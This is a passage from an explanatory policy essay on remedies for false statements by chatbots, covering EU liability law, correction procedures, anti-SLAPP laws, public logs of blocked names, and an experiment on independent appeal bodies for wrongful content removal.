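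It is unclear how far the directive covers a chatbot's advice. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column with harmful health advice was not a defective product. European developers can therefore make much the same argument that protected the American publisher of the mushroom guide. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove.

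National law still governs defamation, so other countries' courts need not follow the Munich ruling. The GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data applies across the EU and costs nothing to use, but enforcement can be slow, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint shows.

### A correction procedure for everyone

A law could require every large developer to provide a free form for reporting false statements, respond to each report within a few weeks and explain its decision. The developer would have to try to correct the model's answer before blocking the person's name, and apply the correction to its API as well as its app. Ordinary people would then have roughly the same access to the company as public officials.

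Such a form still wouldn't help people who don't know about an error. Developers could partly address this by letting people check models' answers about themselves, and by testing answers about a random sample of private individuals. A free form would also attract people who want to hide the truth, so anyone who files one should have to identify the statement and provide some evidence that it is false.

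Penalties could discourage the kind of abuse that researchers found in copyright takedowns. Fiala and Husovec (2022) observe in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* that bad publicity is often the only real consequence of sending a bad notice. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. A heavier penalty might deter honest complainants who have no lawyer and misunderstand the law. Limiting fines to people who knowingly lie would avoid most of this risk, although it is hard to prove that someone knew a claim was false.

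Anti-SLAPP laws deal with weak lawsuits brought to silence critics. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation." Most American states have such a law, but there is no federal equivalent. California's usually pauses discovery until the plaintiff shows a probability of winning, and makes a plaintiff who fails pay the defendant's lawyers. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 on early dismissal of manifestly unfounded suits, but it covers only cases with a cross-border element.

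If anti-SLAPP laws protect AI output, they could save a developer a lot of money without changing its decision about whether to block a name. If blocking a name costs $600 and avoids a 20% chance of a claim, blocking saves money as long as the average claim costs more than $3,000. To change that decision, an anti-SLAPP law would therefore have to deter threats as well as make suits cheaper to defeat.

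Making losing plaintiffs pay the developer's legal fees could also hurt the people who most need a remedy. Someone a chatbot falsely accused of a crime might not dare to sue if they risked paying for OpenAI's lawyers. A plaintiff with good evidence should survive an early motion, but may not have that evidence before discovery. One compromise would make only public figures pay the developer's fees, since they are more likely to have the money and other ways to reply.

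### Public logs and independent appeals

A public log would list the names and subjects that a developer has restricted, with the reasons. Journalists could then see whether politicians were getting blocks that other people couldn't get, and researchers could compare a model's answers before and after a restriction. But a log could draw attention to the accusation that a private person wanted to escape. The DSA is a partial precedent, because it requires platforms to submit their reasons for removing posts, with personal data left out, to a public database. A developer could publish the names of public figures and give only totals for everyone else.

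Fiala and Husovec tested whether an outside appeal body could reduce wrongful removals. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, who played in pairs for money. One student in each pair represented an internet company and the other a content creator. The company had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. The correct decision was to take the content down if the maze had a solution and keep it up if it didn't. Each time the company wrongly kept something up, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. A wrongful removal cost the creator four tokens.

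The creator could pay two tokens to protest, but a protest had only a 25% chance of taking effect. In one version of the game, a creator whose protest failed could also pay five tokens to appeal. A successful appeal reversed the removal and gave the creator eight tokens in compensation. The students didn't know that the game represented content removal.

| Result in the last 15 rounds | Without appeals | With appeals |
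|---|---|---|
| Initial decisions that were wrongful removals | 30% | 19% |
| Removals that creators protested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Company's earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Most of the improvement came from the appeal rulings. The companies' first decisions became clearly more accurate only for easy mazes, where they rose from 61% to 74% correct. Accuracy hardly changed for difficult mazes, which are more like a dispute over a councillor's business dealings. Fiala and Husovec also programmed the appeal body never to make a mistake, so a real one would achieve less.

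The DSA now lets users of online platforms appeal to outside bodies, usually free or for a small fee, and platforms pay the costs when they lose. But the final law made the decisions non-binding, unlike the version Fiala and Husovec considered, and it deals mainly with users' posts rather than chatbot-written text.

For AI developers, a fee for losing an appeal would probably be too small to matter. In the earlier example, blocking the local official cost $600 and avoided $40,000 in expected claims. If the developer paid $1,000 for each appeal it lost, it would have to lose about 40 a year before the block stopped saving money. Legal protection could have more effect. In the experiment, a company that followed the appeal body's decision faced no further legal risk from that case. If the law gave developers the same protection for answers the body had approved, they would no longer have a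 legal reason to withhold those answers. The protection should cover only the statements the body reviewed, or it would also cover new falsehoods about the official.

Someone still has to appeal, and few chatbot users will bother over one missing answer. Fiala and Husovec suggest letting people refer cases cheaply to charities and other organisations. A press group that found a councillor's name in a public log could then appeal on behalf of every voter whose questions about the councillor were refused.
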